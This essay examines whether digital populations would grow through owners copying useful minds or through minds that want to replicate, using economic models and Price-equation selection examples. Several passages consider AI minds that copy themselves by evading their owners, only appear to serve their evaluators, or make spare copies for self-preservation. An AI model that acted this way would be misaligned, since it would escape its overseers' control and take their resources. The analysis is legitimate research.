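# Who drives the growth of digital populations: owners who pay for copies, or minds that want to replicate

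## Three separate questions: who wants a copy, who decides, and who pays

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be either a brain emulation, which reproduces the workings of a particular human brain, or an AI system trained without copying anyone's brain. The term leaves open whether the mind is conscious. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any present AI system deserves to be called a mind. But unlike an animal, either kind of digital mind could be copied exactly by whoever controls its files, and the copy could start running immediately.

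Digital minds could become very numerous very quickly, and there are two main accounts of what would drive the growth. The first is owner demand, in which people or firms copy a mind because they expect to gain from the copy. The second is that some minds want more copies of themselves, act on that wish, and come to outnumber the minds that do not care. An owner here is whoever has the power to copy, run or stop a mind, and may be the mind itself. A buyer is whoever pays for a copy's running time or output.

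Human population growth can reasonably be explained by a wish to multiply, because parents usually want the child, decide to have it and bear most of the cost. The loan marketplace LendingTree estimates that raising an American child to 18 costs $303,418 before college, according to its 2026 figures in CBS News' *Raising a child now costs over $300,000 in the U.S., study finds*. Taxpayers without children also contribute, but their share is smaller than it appears from public budgets alone. *Taxing Reproduction* (Gál, Vanhuysse and Medgyesi, 2023) counted private money and unpaid household labour as well as taxes in twelve European countries. According to the researchers' summary in ScienceNordic, parents paid about a quarter less in net taxes than non-parents, but contributed over two and a half times as much once private time and money were included.

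Because the same people want children, decide to have them and pay for them, demographers can sensibly ask whether people who want many children will become more common. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argued that they will. Let *f* be the average number of children per woman and *θ* the average family size that children grow up in, which is larger than *f* because big families contain more children. If a share *h*² of the variation in family size is genetic, average fertility rises by *h*²(*θ* − *f*) each generation. Collins and Page set *h*² at 0.3 and assumed a Poisson distribution of family sizes, for which *θ* is *f* + 1. Fertility in countries that have finished their long decline then rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation. Their median forecast for 2100 was 12.4 billion people, compared with 11.3 billion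 without inheritance.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues replied in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that inheritance alone does not guarantee long-term growth. In their model, women in a high-fertility group have *F* daughters each, and a share *p* of those daughters keep the group's preference for large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. In their worked example, *F* is 1.2 and *p* is 0.8, which gives 0.96, and the population shrinks even though some daughters of low-fertility mothers join the high-fertility group. Family size is also only weakly inherited in practice. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports around 4 percent higher fertility for each additional sibling.

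Software changes both numbers in that product. A copied file carries over everything, so *p* is 1 at the moment of copying, and any preference for having copies passes on intact. That makes the argument from inheritance much stronger for digital minds than for humans. But *F*, the number of copies, depends on who controls the files and who will pay for the computer, so it no longer follows from what the mind wants.

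### What a copy costs

For a brain emulation, the thing to copy is a record of every small unit of the brain, including its internal state and connections. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined reading out the state of one emulation, or "upload", and writing it into a second artificial brain while the original carried on. For a trained AI system, the equivalent is a set of files holding the model's numerical parameters and any memories the system has built up. A file on a disk costs little to keep, but it does nothing. Here, "copy" or "instance" means a running digital mind, which needs processors, fast memory and electricity for as long as it runs.

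How much hardware a copy needs is a guess. Hanson assumed 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, about 125 terabytes, for a brain running at ordinary human speed. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts on minds that run on computers and have subjective experience, includes a similar figure for processing. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, a trillion such minds would need 10²⁷ in total. Some respondents thought this much effective computing power might already exist when the first digital mind appears, while others thought capital and energy were the tighter limits.

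Copies of a digital mind avoid the main expense of human reproduction because, as Hanson noted, they start with whatever the original knew and need no upbringing or professional training. Somebody has to pay to scan and educate the original, or to train the AI system, but only once, however many copies follow. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey concluded that, because training an AI system currently costs so much more than running one, an organisation able to create a digital mind would also have the hardware to run thousands or millions of copies soon afterwards.

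*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the standard account of how fast digital populations could grow. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it produce enough to cover its cost, so a population that starts with a few expensive minds could grow exponentially, or faster, until it meets some other limit. For illustration, if each copy earned enough above its running costs to buy hardware for one more copy every three months, and all the surplus went into hardware, the population would double each quarter and grow a thousandfold in two and a half years. A human population in which every couple raised four children would need ten generations, or some 250 to 300 years, to grow as much. Earnings would fall, however, once millions of identical workers competed for the same jobs.

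Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that an owner can delete a mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. Economic pressure might then favour frequent deletion, and it could be that the population hardly grows despite a very high rate of copying.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay written for the research firm Arb Research, objects that the paper calls it "plausible" that a digital mind will be cheaper to sustain than a human but offers little argument beyond the falling price of computers. The objection is fair, but it only slightly weakens the claim that digital minds could multiply quickly. Rapid multiplication requires only that each copy quickly earn back the cost of its hardware, and even an expensive copy can do that if its work is valuable enough. Cost matters more in determining who can afford to make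 copies. If running a mind stays expensive, a mind that strongly wants copies but has no money won't be able to pay for any.

### Four arrangements

Once wanting, deciding and paying come apart, they can recombine in several ways. Hanson's essay supplies an example of each of the main ones.

| Who decides | Who pays | Example from Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| The mind | The mind, out of its own wealth | An emulation who would like the company buys a brain and body for a second self |
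| The mind | A lender, whom the copy repays | A copy begins life owing the price of its brain and body, and works off the debt |
| An owner, with the mind's consent | The owner or a buyer | A lawyer who is neutral about having copies accepts someone else's offer to fund one |
| An owner alone | The owner or a buyer | Pirates steal one copy of an emulation and force millions of duplicates to work |

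Software that nobody would call a mind already pays for its own copies. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money (2026)* describes EternalSeedBox, a program that rents commercial servers with Bitcoin and installs copies of itself on them. It does this because its developers programmed it to, not because it wants to, and it continues for as long as it has money.

A mind that borrows to pay for copies has to satisfy a lender that it can repay. Even a mind that spends its own money has usually had to earn it from someone. Buyers therefore influence the number of copies even when the mind formally makes every decision, unless the mind has independent wealth.

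A mind's consent constrains an owner only if refusal would stop the copying. An owner who can choose among many minds, or design new ones, can look for one that will agree. Shulman and Bostrom raise a version of this worry when they ask whether there is something wrong with engineering the preferences of new minds to ensure their consent.

In ordinary commercial practice, as in the more lurid case of piracy, the owner alone decides whether to make a copy. A company starts another instance of an AI model when customers want one, and does not ask the model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) likewise describes a present in which humans decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and replicate. Forecasts tend to assume that humans will keep making these decisions. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the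 early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, based partly on the uses that consumers, firms and governments might have for them. Shiller thinks interest, comfort and felt need will limit the total more than computing power will, and does not factor in the minds' own preferences about being copied.

### Wish, consent and means

A mind wishes to replicate if it wants more copies of itself to exist even if they serve no other purpose. Consent to copying is weaker. Hanson's lawyer would make no effort to create a copy, but she agrees to one because she judges that the copy would find its life worth living. A mind may also want copies as a means to something else. An AI system with ten thousand contracts to check might start fifty copies of itself and have no interest in them once the work is done.

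All of these can lead to a new copy, so we can't tell them apart from a record of who copied what. They lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If nobody offers to make a copy, a mind that merely consents does nothing. If another program would check the contracts faster, the system that wanted copies as a means will use that program. A mind that wants to replicate keeps looking for ways to make copies in both situations, and may give up other work to do it.

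Caviola and Saad list economic demand and an "internal drive to replicate" as separate reasons their respondents gave for expecting fast growth. They also report the view that runaway growth would probably be the dominant factor if digital minds "are allowed to self-replicate". That condition matters because a mind's drive to replicate adds nothing to the population unless the mind also has the means to pay and either permission or a way to act without it.

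### Copies and lineages

A lineage is all the copies and modified versions that descend from one original digital mind. The number of copies and the number of lineages can move in opposite directions, and costs give some reason to expect that they will. An owner who has paid to train one good mind can copy it for the price of hardware, but starting a new lineage means paying for training again. Hanson thought that, under such conditions, "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job.

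Variety can fall sharply while numbers rise. Ecologists often measure diversity by squaring each type's share of the population, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. By this measure, a population of ten lineages with a hundred copies each scores 10. If that population grows a thousandfold, to a million, and one lineage makes up 91 percent of it while the other nine make up 1 percent each, the score drops to about 1.2.

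Hanson, however, expected large families of copies to do worse in trades that reward creativity, and supposed that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different. Even counting copies requires deciding what counts as one copy, since software can split, merge and share machines. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might converse as a hundred different virtual friends, and counts each friend separately.

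A wish to replicate could become common without causing any copying. If nearly all digital minds were copied from a few originals, and an owner happened to pick an original with that wish, its copies would have the wish too. Finding the wish in most of a population therefore would not show that it drove the growth.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that where owners decide which minds to copy, selection favours usefulness to owners over the wish to replicate, because useful minds leave more copies and their traits become more common. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that natural selection made organisms care about their own survival and that of their offspring, whereas people select AI systems for being useful, so the systems should tend towards flattery and submission, with no urge to dominate. *The Coevolution and Coexistence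 of Humans and AI* cautions that an AI system might only appear to serve the people who evaluate it, or might replicate through channels they do not control. The two traits can also be compatible, since a mind that wants copies and knows that owners copy useful minds has good reason to work hard.

Cases in which a breeder, firm or experimenter controls copying would support the claim if the kinds that spread are those that serve the controller, while any drive to reproduce weakens or makes no difference. Kinds that spread under such control because of their own drive to reproduce would count against it, whether they deceived the controller, escaped, or were more useful because of that drive.

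## Economic theory: how many copies each arrangement produces

An economist would predict the number of copies by comparing what one more copy could earn with what it would cost to run. As long as it would earn more, somebody has a reason to make it. But each new copy lowers the pay of every other copy doing the same work, so copying should stop once pay falls to whatever the people making the copies will accept. Owner demand and the minds' own wishes can both affect what pay is acceptable, and economists have built arguments on each.

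### The contract lawyer's price

*If Uploads Come First* builds this reasoning in steps, starting with the neutral contract lawyer and the offer to fund a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start from scratch. In Hanson's account, the lawyer's decision depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any wealth it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

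If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start life in debt for its brain and body and still be glad to exist, so the lawyer needs neither savings nor a benefactor. Hanson next drops the assumption that she is neutral. She might enjoy her copies' company, which would lower the income at which she agrees to make them, and dislike competing with them for work, which would raise it. There should still be some expected income at which she will make copies.

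Such a lawyer keeps making copies of herself until wages fall to her minimum, unless someone stops her by force. Hanson argued that it would hardly matter if most emulations refused to think this way, as they might. A few willing lawyers, just enough that they could not collude to keep wages up, could push pay across the profession down to about the lowest wage any of them would accept. Many existing contract lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number rose, and a large share of the profession would be copies of one woman. Wages would fall more slowly in trades that no emulation had yet learned, because they would also have to cover the cost of training.

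Pay could fall until almost no capable emulation thought a copy worth making, or until copies could no longer afford the upkeep that kept them productive. Hanson conceded that pay would stop falling early if values stayed as they are now, because few people whose emulations would be productive would work for a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker running. But people who accept low wages leave more copies, so their values become more common. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values" to fund, because those people would be the most likely to repay.

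A lawyer can fill the profession with her copies by asking less than other lawyers do for her agreement to be copied, even if she has no wish to replicate.

### Copying for its own sake

The essay also covers the second driver, minds that want to replicate. Hanson wrote that the population could explode if enough emulations "desire to, can afford to, and are allowed to" copy themselves. He compared an emulation considering a copy to a parent considering a child, and thought it was hard to predict whether emulations would value copies more or less than people value children.

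Like Collins and Page, Hanson thought that people who want large families could become more common. He gave the example of the Hutterites, a religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. Economic growth has so far outpaced this process in humans, who reproduce slowly. Emulations could copy themselves fast enough for the process to matter again, and its main limits would then be economic and political. Hanson put the economic limit as a question: "Who would want to pay how much to make upload copies?"

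Because copies have to be paid for, Hanson predicted that emulations who "go wild in copying" because they like the idea would become more numerous in the short term but later lose out in both population and wealth. Those too reluctant to copy would also lose out. Over many rounds of copying, selection should favour the lineages that earn the highest long-term return, whether they put their money into new copies, new skills or leisure. Selection should also change attitudes to death. A copy that will probably go broke but might pay off enormously can be a good investment, and lineages that see losing a copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening will make more such investments.

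This prediction assumes that the eager lineage is impatient. A mind that wanted as many copies as possible in a thousand years would not spend money on unprofitable copies today. It would invest like any shrewd owner and should do just as well. Hanson's argument is therefore strong when applied to minds that copy indiscriminately, but much weaker when applied to minds that replicate patiently, which an observer could hardly distinguish from minds that want to get rich.

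### Who decides in Hanson's later work

Who decides to make copies matters little in the growth model from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, because the equations are the same whether machines are autonomous or owned. Machines intelligent enough to do human jobs join human workers in a single supply of labour. Investors move their money between these machines and ordinary computers until both pay the same return. This requires whoever pays for a new machine to get the money back out of its wages, which Hanson notes can happen "via either autonomous machines who repay their debts, or via directly owned machines".

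With deliberately conservative figures, including computer prices that halve every two years, Hanson's model economy goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, and the figures imply that the workforce, by then nearly all machines, doubles about every ten months. Growth is slower if some jobs stay exclusively human, perhaps because people like being served by a person. In one variation of the model with such jobs, the economy doubles every 27 months.

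None of these equations has a term for what the machines want. Hanson assumed that the number of machines could grow as fast as the demand for labour, so the omission isn't evidence that their wishes would have no effect.

In *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), an emulation with an established role typically gets a request to approve a new copy, and can first ask about the copy's job, location and friends. Some emulations let anyone copy and run them. Hanson suggests that those who can veto copies will feel a stronger ownership of their existence. Many legal regimes could govern copying, but most of the book depends only on emulations usually being created to fill jobs worth a few times the cost of their hardware. Strong global coordination could prevent this, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

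A mind's veto over being copied would barely limit the total number of copies, because another mind could take the job. Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand people have had their brains scanned for the job market and a thousand useful adjustments to emulated minds are available. This assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan quoted these assumptions on the economics site Econlib.

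Very few willing lineages could be enough to drive wages down. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that the wage for a type of job must fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes "to get two productive ems to compete". A lineage can hold out for high pay only until it has one rival. If each lineage acts as a unit, the number of copies depends on the price asked by the second most willing lineage, however strongly the others object.

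### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when ownership matters. Suppose that when *N* copies of a lawyer are working, they each earn the same amount, 100,000/√*N* dollars a year, because they do identical work. A single copy would earn $100,000, a hundred would earn $10,000 each, and ten thousand would earn $1,000 each. Running a copy costs $1,000 a year, including repayments on its hardware.

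Competing owners each add a copy whenever it will earn more than $1,000, so they stop at 10,000 copies. A self-owned mind that is indifferent to being copied, and requires only that each copy cover its costs, also reaches 10,000 copies, as long as its copies decide separately whether to make more.

A self-owned mind that insists that every copy earn $1,000 a year above its cost stops copying itself when pay falls to $2,000 a year, which happens at 2,500 copies.

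A single monopoly owner also makes 2,500 copies, but for a different reason. *N* copies earn a total of 100,000√*N* dollars. Because each new copy lowers the pay of all the others, it adds only about 50,000/√*N* dollars to the total, half of what that copy earns. The monopolist stops adding copies when this increase equals the $1,000 cost of running one. The monopolist and the reluctant mind make the same number of copies only because of the figures chosen here. A mind that wanted only $500 above cost would make 4,444.

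Finally, suppose a mind values the existence of each copy at $200 a year, apart from anything the copy earns. It keeps making copies until pay falls to $800 a year, which happens at 15,625 copies. Each copy then loses $200 a year, for a total of $3.125 million, which the mind must cover with outside wealth.

| Who controls copying | Copies | Yearly pay per copy | Yearly surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
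| Competing owners | 10,000 | $1,000 | None |
| Self-owned mind, indifferent to copying | 10,000 | $1,000 | None |
| Self-owned mind, wants $1,000 above cost | 2,500 | $2,000 | $2.5 million, kept by the copies |
| Single monopoly owner | 2,500 | $2,000 | $2.5 million, kept by the owner |
| Self-owned mind, values each copy at $200 | 15,625 | $800 | Loss of $3.125 million |

### When ownership changes the number

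When a mind is indifferent to being copied, self-ownership and competitive outside ownership produce the same number of copies but differ in who gains. When only 2,500 of the eventual 10,000 copies exist, each earns $1,000 more than it costs. Copies that own themselves keep that surplus, minus whatever they owe lenders; otherwise it goes to the investors who own them. Once competition has eliminated the surplus, the people who buy legal work benefit from low prices. Similarly, in Hanson's growth model, the incomes of humans in general could rise quickly while wages collapsed, provided humans kept a constant share of all capital, either by owning the machines or by lending to them.

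A mind's reluctance reduces the number of copies it has, but it reduces the total only if nobody else will do the work. If one mind insists on $1,000 above cost and several other lineages will settle for $200, pay drops to $1,200 and the market ends up with about 6,900 copies, none of them from the mind that held out for more.

An eager mind has the opposite effect. Its copies bring pay down to $800, less than it costs anyone else to run a copy, so profit-seeking owners withdraw and one lineage takes over the whole market. The lineage needs a fortune to cover its losses. If invested at 5 percent, $62.5 million could cover them forever, while $50 million would run out in about 33 years. The larger fortune never grows, because the lineage spends all the income on copies. If rival owners reinvest their profits, the eager lineage gradually becomes a small part of a growing economy, much as Hanson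 predicted. If they spend their profits instead, it could keep its lead indefinitely.

Cheaper hardware increases the effect of a given wish to replicate. If a copy costs $500 a year to run instead of $1,000, competing owners make 40,000 copies, and a mind that still values each copy at $200 makes about 111,000. That is nearly three times as many as the owners make, compared with about one and a half times as many at $1,000. The mind's losses also grow, to about $22 million a year.

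The copies themselves could hold market power instead of an outside owner. Hanson expected some families of copies to make decisions centrally and prevent individual members from making more copies, so that the family could charge enough to recover the cost of training. A family with a skill that nobody else had would choose to have 2,500 copies, as the monopolist would, and keep the $2.5 million for itself.

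A self-owned copy can also stop repaying its loan, which is a problem for lenders but not for an owner who can switch the copy off. If $600 of the $1,000 running cost is loan repayment, and lenders expect one copy in five to default, they would have to charge $750 to break even. This would raise the cost of a copy to $1,150 a year and reduce the number of copies to about 7,600. A yearly tax of $150 per copy would have the same effect. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse anyone whose family included a deliberate defaulter, or could lend to a family as a whole, but noted that the law would have to allow it.

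### Would buyers choose slaves?

The lawyer in these examples bargains over her terms. Caplan thought buyers would avoid minds that bargain. In a review for Econlib (2016), he asked why buyers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, since they would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. In another Econlib post (2016), he added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on scaring them into compliance.

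In a later, fuller version of the argument, Caplan predicted that neither most humans nor their legal systems would see emulations as human. At first, humans would control which brains they copied and the conditions the copies faced. With no moral or legal barrier, they would follow their self-interest, and slavery would be one of their options. Slave owners have generally had to guess how much a worker could do, but the owner of an emulation could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and hold all later copies to that standard. Docile copies would be unlikely to organise a rebellion, so human control would last. Caplan concluded that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He doubts that they would be conscious, and on that view he called the scenario a great outcome.

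Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that threats of pain do not motivate them. Pain seems to be useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Workers have also varied widely in how much they submit to while remaining recognisably human. For example, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week from about 1820 to 1850.

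Caplan replied on Econlib that research on motivation deals with workers who are free to quit. Stalin's leading nuclear scientists could not quit, worked in fear of execution, and soon produced a bomb. Their case shows that people can do highly complex work under terror, but without a similar group who were free to leave, we can't tell whether terror made them more productive.

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, compares total control of slaves with looser arrangements. Total control suits jobs like rowing a galley or picking cotton. An owner can instead allow slaves some discretion and income, or hold a debt against workers who are otherwise free. Most jobs for emulations would be complex, and the looser arrangements work better for those. Hanson concluded that slavery would probably add little because it harms motivation, and that "debt should be good enough".

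Slavery also offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, as Hanson told io9. In the worked example, enslaving one of the 10,000 copies would earn an owner nothing, because running the copy uses up its whole income. But *The Age of Em* allows for wages of up to about four times the cost of hardware. Training would absorb part of the difference, though an owner might still profit.

Hanson's case against docility itself is weaker. He found no data on whether slave buyers valued it, but noted that psychologists class it with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive. This correlation across ordinary people would not stop a buyer from finding one person who is both docile and brilliant and copying that person a million times. Hanson makes the same point about slavery, saying that copies of even one productive enslaved emulation could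 fill a whole sector. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, also disputes the history in the post, arguing that some of its statements are wrong and others are open to reasonable challenge.

The first people scanned might be able to bargain. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson noted that early scanning would destroy the brain, so either the volunteers expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will. That leverage protects the originals when they volunteer but does less for their copies later, and Hanson admitted that attitudes to slavery could change.

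Human owners might also know less than Caplan supposes. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that emulations could run so fast that they would live through three or four years between an owner's daily checks. Companies that gave their emulated managers more discretion would probably outcompete those that waited for human instructions. Digital minds would then make many of the decisions about copying, even if humans still owned the companies.

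The dispute makes little difference to the number of copies. Whether a buyer finds a docile mind or a lender finds a willing one, the result is close to 10,000 copies. If coercion made each copy a tenth less productive, the number would be 8,100. Caplan and Hanson disagree far more about the emulations' temperament and who gets the income. In their exchange in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan expects humans to hold all the wealth, while Hanson expects the human share to shrink slowly. They also disagree about the speed of growth. Caplan expects obstacles such as zoning rules and scarce natural resources to slow any expansion, and wrote in his Econlib review that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's economic growth rate.

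In a comment under Caplan's rejoinder, Bill Woolsey raised a problem that neither side had settled. In Malthus's 1798 argument that population growth drives wages down to subsistence, sexual desire produces the children, but nothing comparable produces emulations. People build hardware for some purpose and run as much software as that purpose requires, so why would anyone devote nearly all of society's resources to running more minds?

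Hanson told Woolsey in an earlier Econlib thread that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy and cooling. This explains what the economy would make, but not why it would keep growing. Growth requires somebody who prefers reinvesting income to spending it, whether human shareholders who want to be richer or minds that want more copies. In either case, owners who reinvest will control a growing share of the hardware, so the theory of owner demand still depends on somebody wanting to accumulate.

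### Wages below subsistence

Economists now make the wage argument mostly about AI systems. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people with others, and average wages rose. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI writes that artificial general intelligence, defined as technology that can substitute for human workers in every kind of labour, might break that pattern because it could also do any new tasks that come along.

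Barnett starts from a standard formula in which output is *Y* = *AL*^*a*^*K*^*b*^. *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *A* is the level of technology, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is *aAL*^*a*−1^*K*^*b*^. If technology and capital stay fixed, the wage falls as *L* rises, because *a* is less than 1. When *a* is one half, the wage is proportional to 1/√*L*, as in the example of the lawyer.

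Technology and capital would grow too, because AI systems could help do research and build factories. Barnett thinks this might keep wages up for many years. If capital grew in proportion to labour and nothing else were scarce, wages would not have to fall. But land and energy are limited. Once technological progress slows, adding workers and machines to a fixed stock of such resources lowers output per worker. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within a hundred.

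These wages can fall below what a human needs to live on, because an AI system may need much less to keep running than a person does. In the worked example, if a human lawyer needs $20,000 a year to live on, pay is too low once there are more than 25 lawyers, human or AI. Comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive worker can gain from specialising and trading, does not prevent this. Barnett explains that it implies humans could still find useful work, but not that the work would pay for their food. Barnett's forecast is about wages rather than welfare, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

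The argument holds as long as somebody keeps deploying AI systems while they earn more than they cost, even if the systems do not want copies of themselves. Better technology would then tend to produce more copies without a lasting rise in their pay. If the lawyer's copies became twice as productive, so that each earned 200,000/√*N* dollars, competing owners would increase the number of copies from 10,000 to 40,000, and pay would fall back to $1,000. Copies could stay well paid only if something limited their number, such as a shortage of hardware or an agreement among the lineages not to compete.

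## Evolutionary theory: which traits spread when buyers choose

Wages and hardware costs can explain how many copies a market will support, but not what traits those copies will have, which depends on the lineages they come from. Biologists have a well-developed theory of how traits spread. They built it for organisms that reproduce by themselves, but minds that somebody else copies also meet its basic conditions.

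*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) sets out three conditions under which a population will evolve by natural selection. Individuals must differ in their traits, the differences must affect how many descendants they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Digital minds could easily meet all three conditions, since they would differ in skill and temperament, some would leave more copies than others, and a copy inherits everything its original had.

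Lewontin's conditions do not specify why some individuals leave more descendants. He noted that individuals need not even compete for anything scarce, because if two bacterial strains grow in unlimited broth, the one that divides faster still becomes more common. Boudry and Friederich apply this to AI in *The Selfish Machine*, arguing that the conditions still hold even if intelligent people set all the criteria for which systems to copy. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who select on purpose, then described people who change a breed unintentionally by favouring certain animals. Most buyers of digital minds would probably be like the second group. A firm that renews its subscription to a good accounting assistant very slightly changes the average temperament of digital minds without trying to.

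Selection can also act on things that have no desires and don't copy themselves. Lewontin described experiments in which the biologist Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA molecules with an enzyme that copies them. When the mixture also contained a chemical that slows copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA grows more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes.

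Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated units that never reproduce. The surroundings produce the units, and each unit alters its surroundings in a way that makes them more likely to produce units of its type. At regular intervals the simulation destroys every unit, so that only the alterations remain. Types that altered their surroundings more could still become more common. Similarly, if an office shuts down all its AI assistants every evening, which assistants it starts the next morning depends on how well the previous day's served it, even though none of them did anything to reproduce.

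### The Price equation

George Price, who had been a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, found a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form it is:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

Here *z* is a mind's score on some trait, and *w* is the number of copies it leaves in the next round. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of the two, is positive if minds with higher scores tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if neither is true. It is divided by the average number of copies because only a mind's success relative to the others affects how common the trait becomes. If every mind left ten times as many copies, the population would be larger but the trait would be no more common.

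The formula follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't predict how many copies anyone will make. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defends it as a general definition of selection that separates selection from every other cause of change. The full equation has a second term, transmission, for differences between parents and their offspring. It is zero when all copies are exact.

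Suppose there are four equally common lineages, A to D. Each has a score for how useful it is to buyers, and a second score of 1 if it wants to replicate or 0 if it doesn't. Each round, new copies replace all the old ones. If buyers decide how many copies to make, each mind leaves copies in proportion to its usefulness. If the minds decide, those that want to replicate leave three copies each and the others leave one.

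| Lineage | Usefulness | Wish to replicate | Copies if buyers decide | Copies if minds decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At the start, usefulness averages 2 and the wish averages 0.5. If buyers decide, average usefulness rises to 2.25, and the average wish falls to 0.375 because three of the eight new copies have it. The Price equation gives the same fall. Multiplying each mind's wish score by its number of copies gives 0, 0, 2 and 1, which average 0.75. Subtracting the average wish times the average number of copies, 0.5 × 2, gives a covariance of −0.25. Dividing that by the average of 2 copies gives a change of −0.125.

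If the minds decide, six of the eight new copies have the wish. Its average rises to 0.75 and average usefulness falls to 1.75.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives from the same equation a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. When copying is exact, the mean number of copies per mind rises each round by the variance of that number divided by its mean. In the example, usefulness scores have a variance of 0.5 and a mean of 2, which gives the rise of 0.25. Buyers therefore improve a population faster when its members differ more in usefulness.

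Buyers and minds could also share control over copying. Suppose buyers make copies as before, but each mind with the wish also makes one extra copy of itself, by paying for it or by evading its owner. Five of the ten copies then have the wish, and the average stays at 0.5 in that round and all later ones. The minds made only a fifth of the copies, but this cancels out the effect of the buyers' choices. With two extra copies each, the average would rise to 0.58 in the first round. Buyers can therefore make most of the copies and still fail to reduce the wish, if the wish makes minds only slightly less useful and they have some ability to copy themselves.

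### Traits that spread without anyone choosing them

If A and B have the wish instead of C and D, buyers with the same preferences make the same copies, but five of the eight copies now have the wish, so its average rises to 0.625. No buyer wanted this, and no mind did anything to cause it. This is a correlated response, in which a trait nobody selected for changes because it tends to occur together with one that somebody did select for. For example, when breeders selected foxes only for tameness, the foxes' appearance also changed.

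When buyers copy minds in proportion to usefulness, the change in the average strength of the wish to replicate equals the covariance between that strength and usefulness, divided by average usefulness. Buyers' opinion of the wish matters only if it changes how useful they consider a mind.

The covariance can change from one round to the next. If A and D have the wish, it is unrelated to usefulness at first, so its average stays at 0.5 in the first round. But A becomes more common in that round, so the average rises to 0.56 in the second and 0.97 by the tenth. Whichever minds start with the wish, ten rounds of buyers' choices leave A with about 97 percent of the population, and nearly every mind has whatever traits A happened to have. Sexual reproduction would have mixed A's skills with other temperaments, but copying keeps A's skills and temperament together. In the long run, whether the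 most useful mind wants copies matters more than whether useful minds in general tend to want them. If most digital minds descend from a few originals, luck could largely determine whether the most useful one does.

An owner who dislikes a trait that spread by luck can look for an equally useful mind without it. A wish to replicate would be harder to get rid of if it had the same source as the mind's usefulness. Initiative might be one such source. A busy owner will pay more for a mind that starts work without waiting for instructions, but such a mind might also start copies of itself without being told to. An ambitious mind might copy itself because it could accomplish more with help.

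Persistence might lead to copying through self-preservation. Boudry and Friederich cite an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that staying in existence helps with almost any goal, so AI systems will tend to seek it unless someone builds them not to. A digital mind that seeks to stay in existence has an obvious reason to make a spare copy, which could survive if the original were lost.

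These are all reasons to make copies as a means to something else. Selection for initiative, ambition or persistence therefore seems more likely to produce minds that copy themselves when it is useful than minds that value copies for their own sake. The difference may not matter to an owner, since either kind of mind could fill the owner's hardware with unwanted copies.

The link may be closer for brain emulations. Hanson expected falling wages to favour capable people "who value life even when life is hard". Such people might also come to think that more lives like theirs would be good. People who volunteer to be copied could also be unusually fond of copying from the start.

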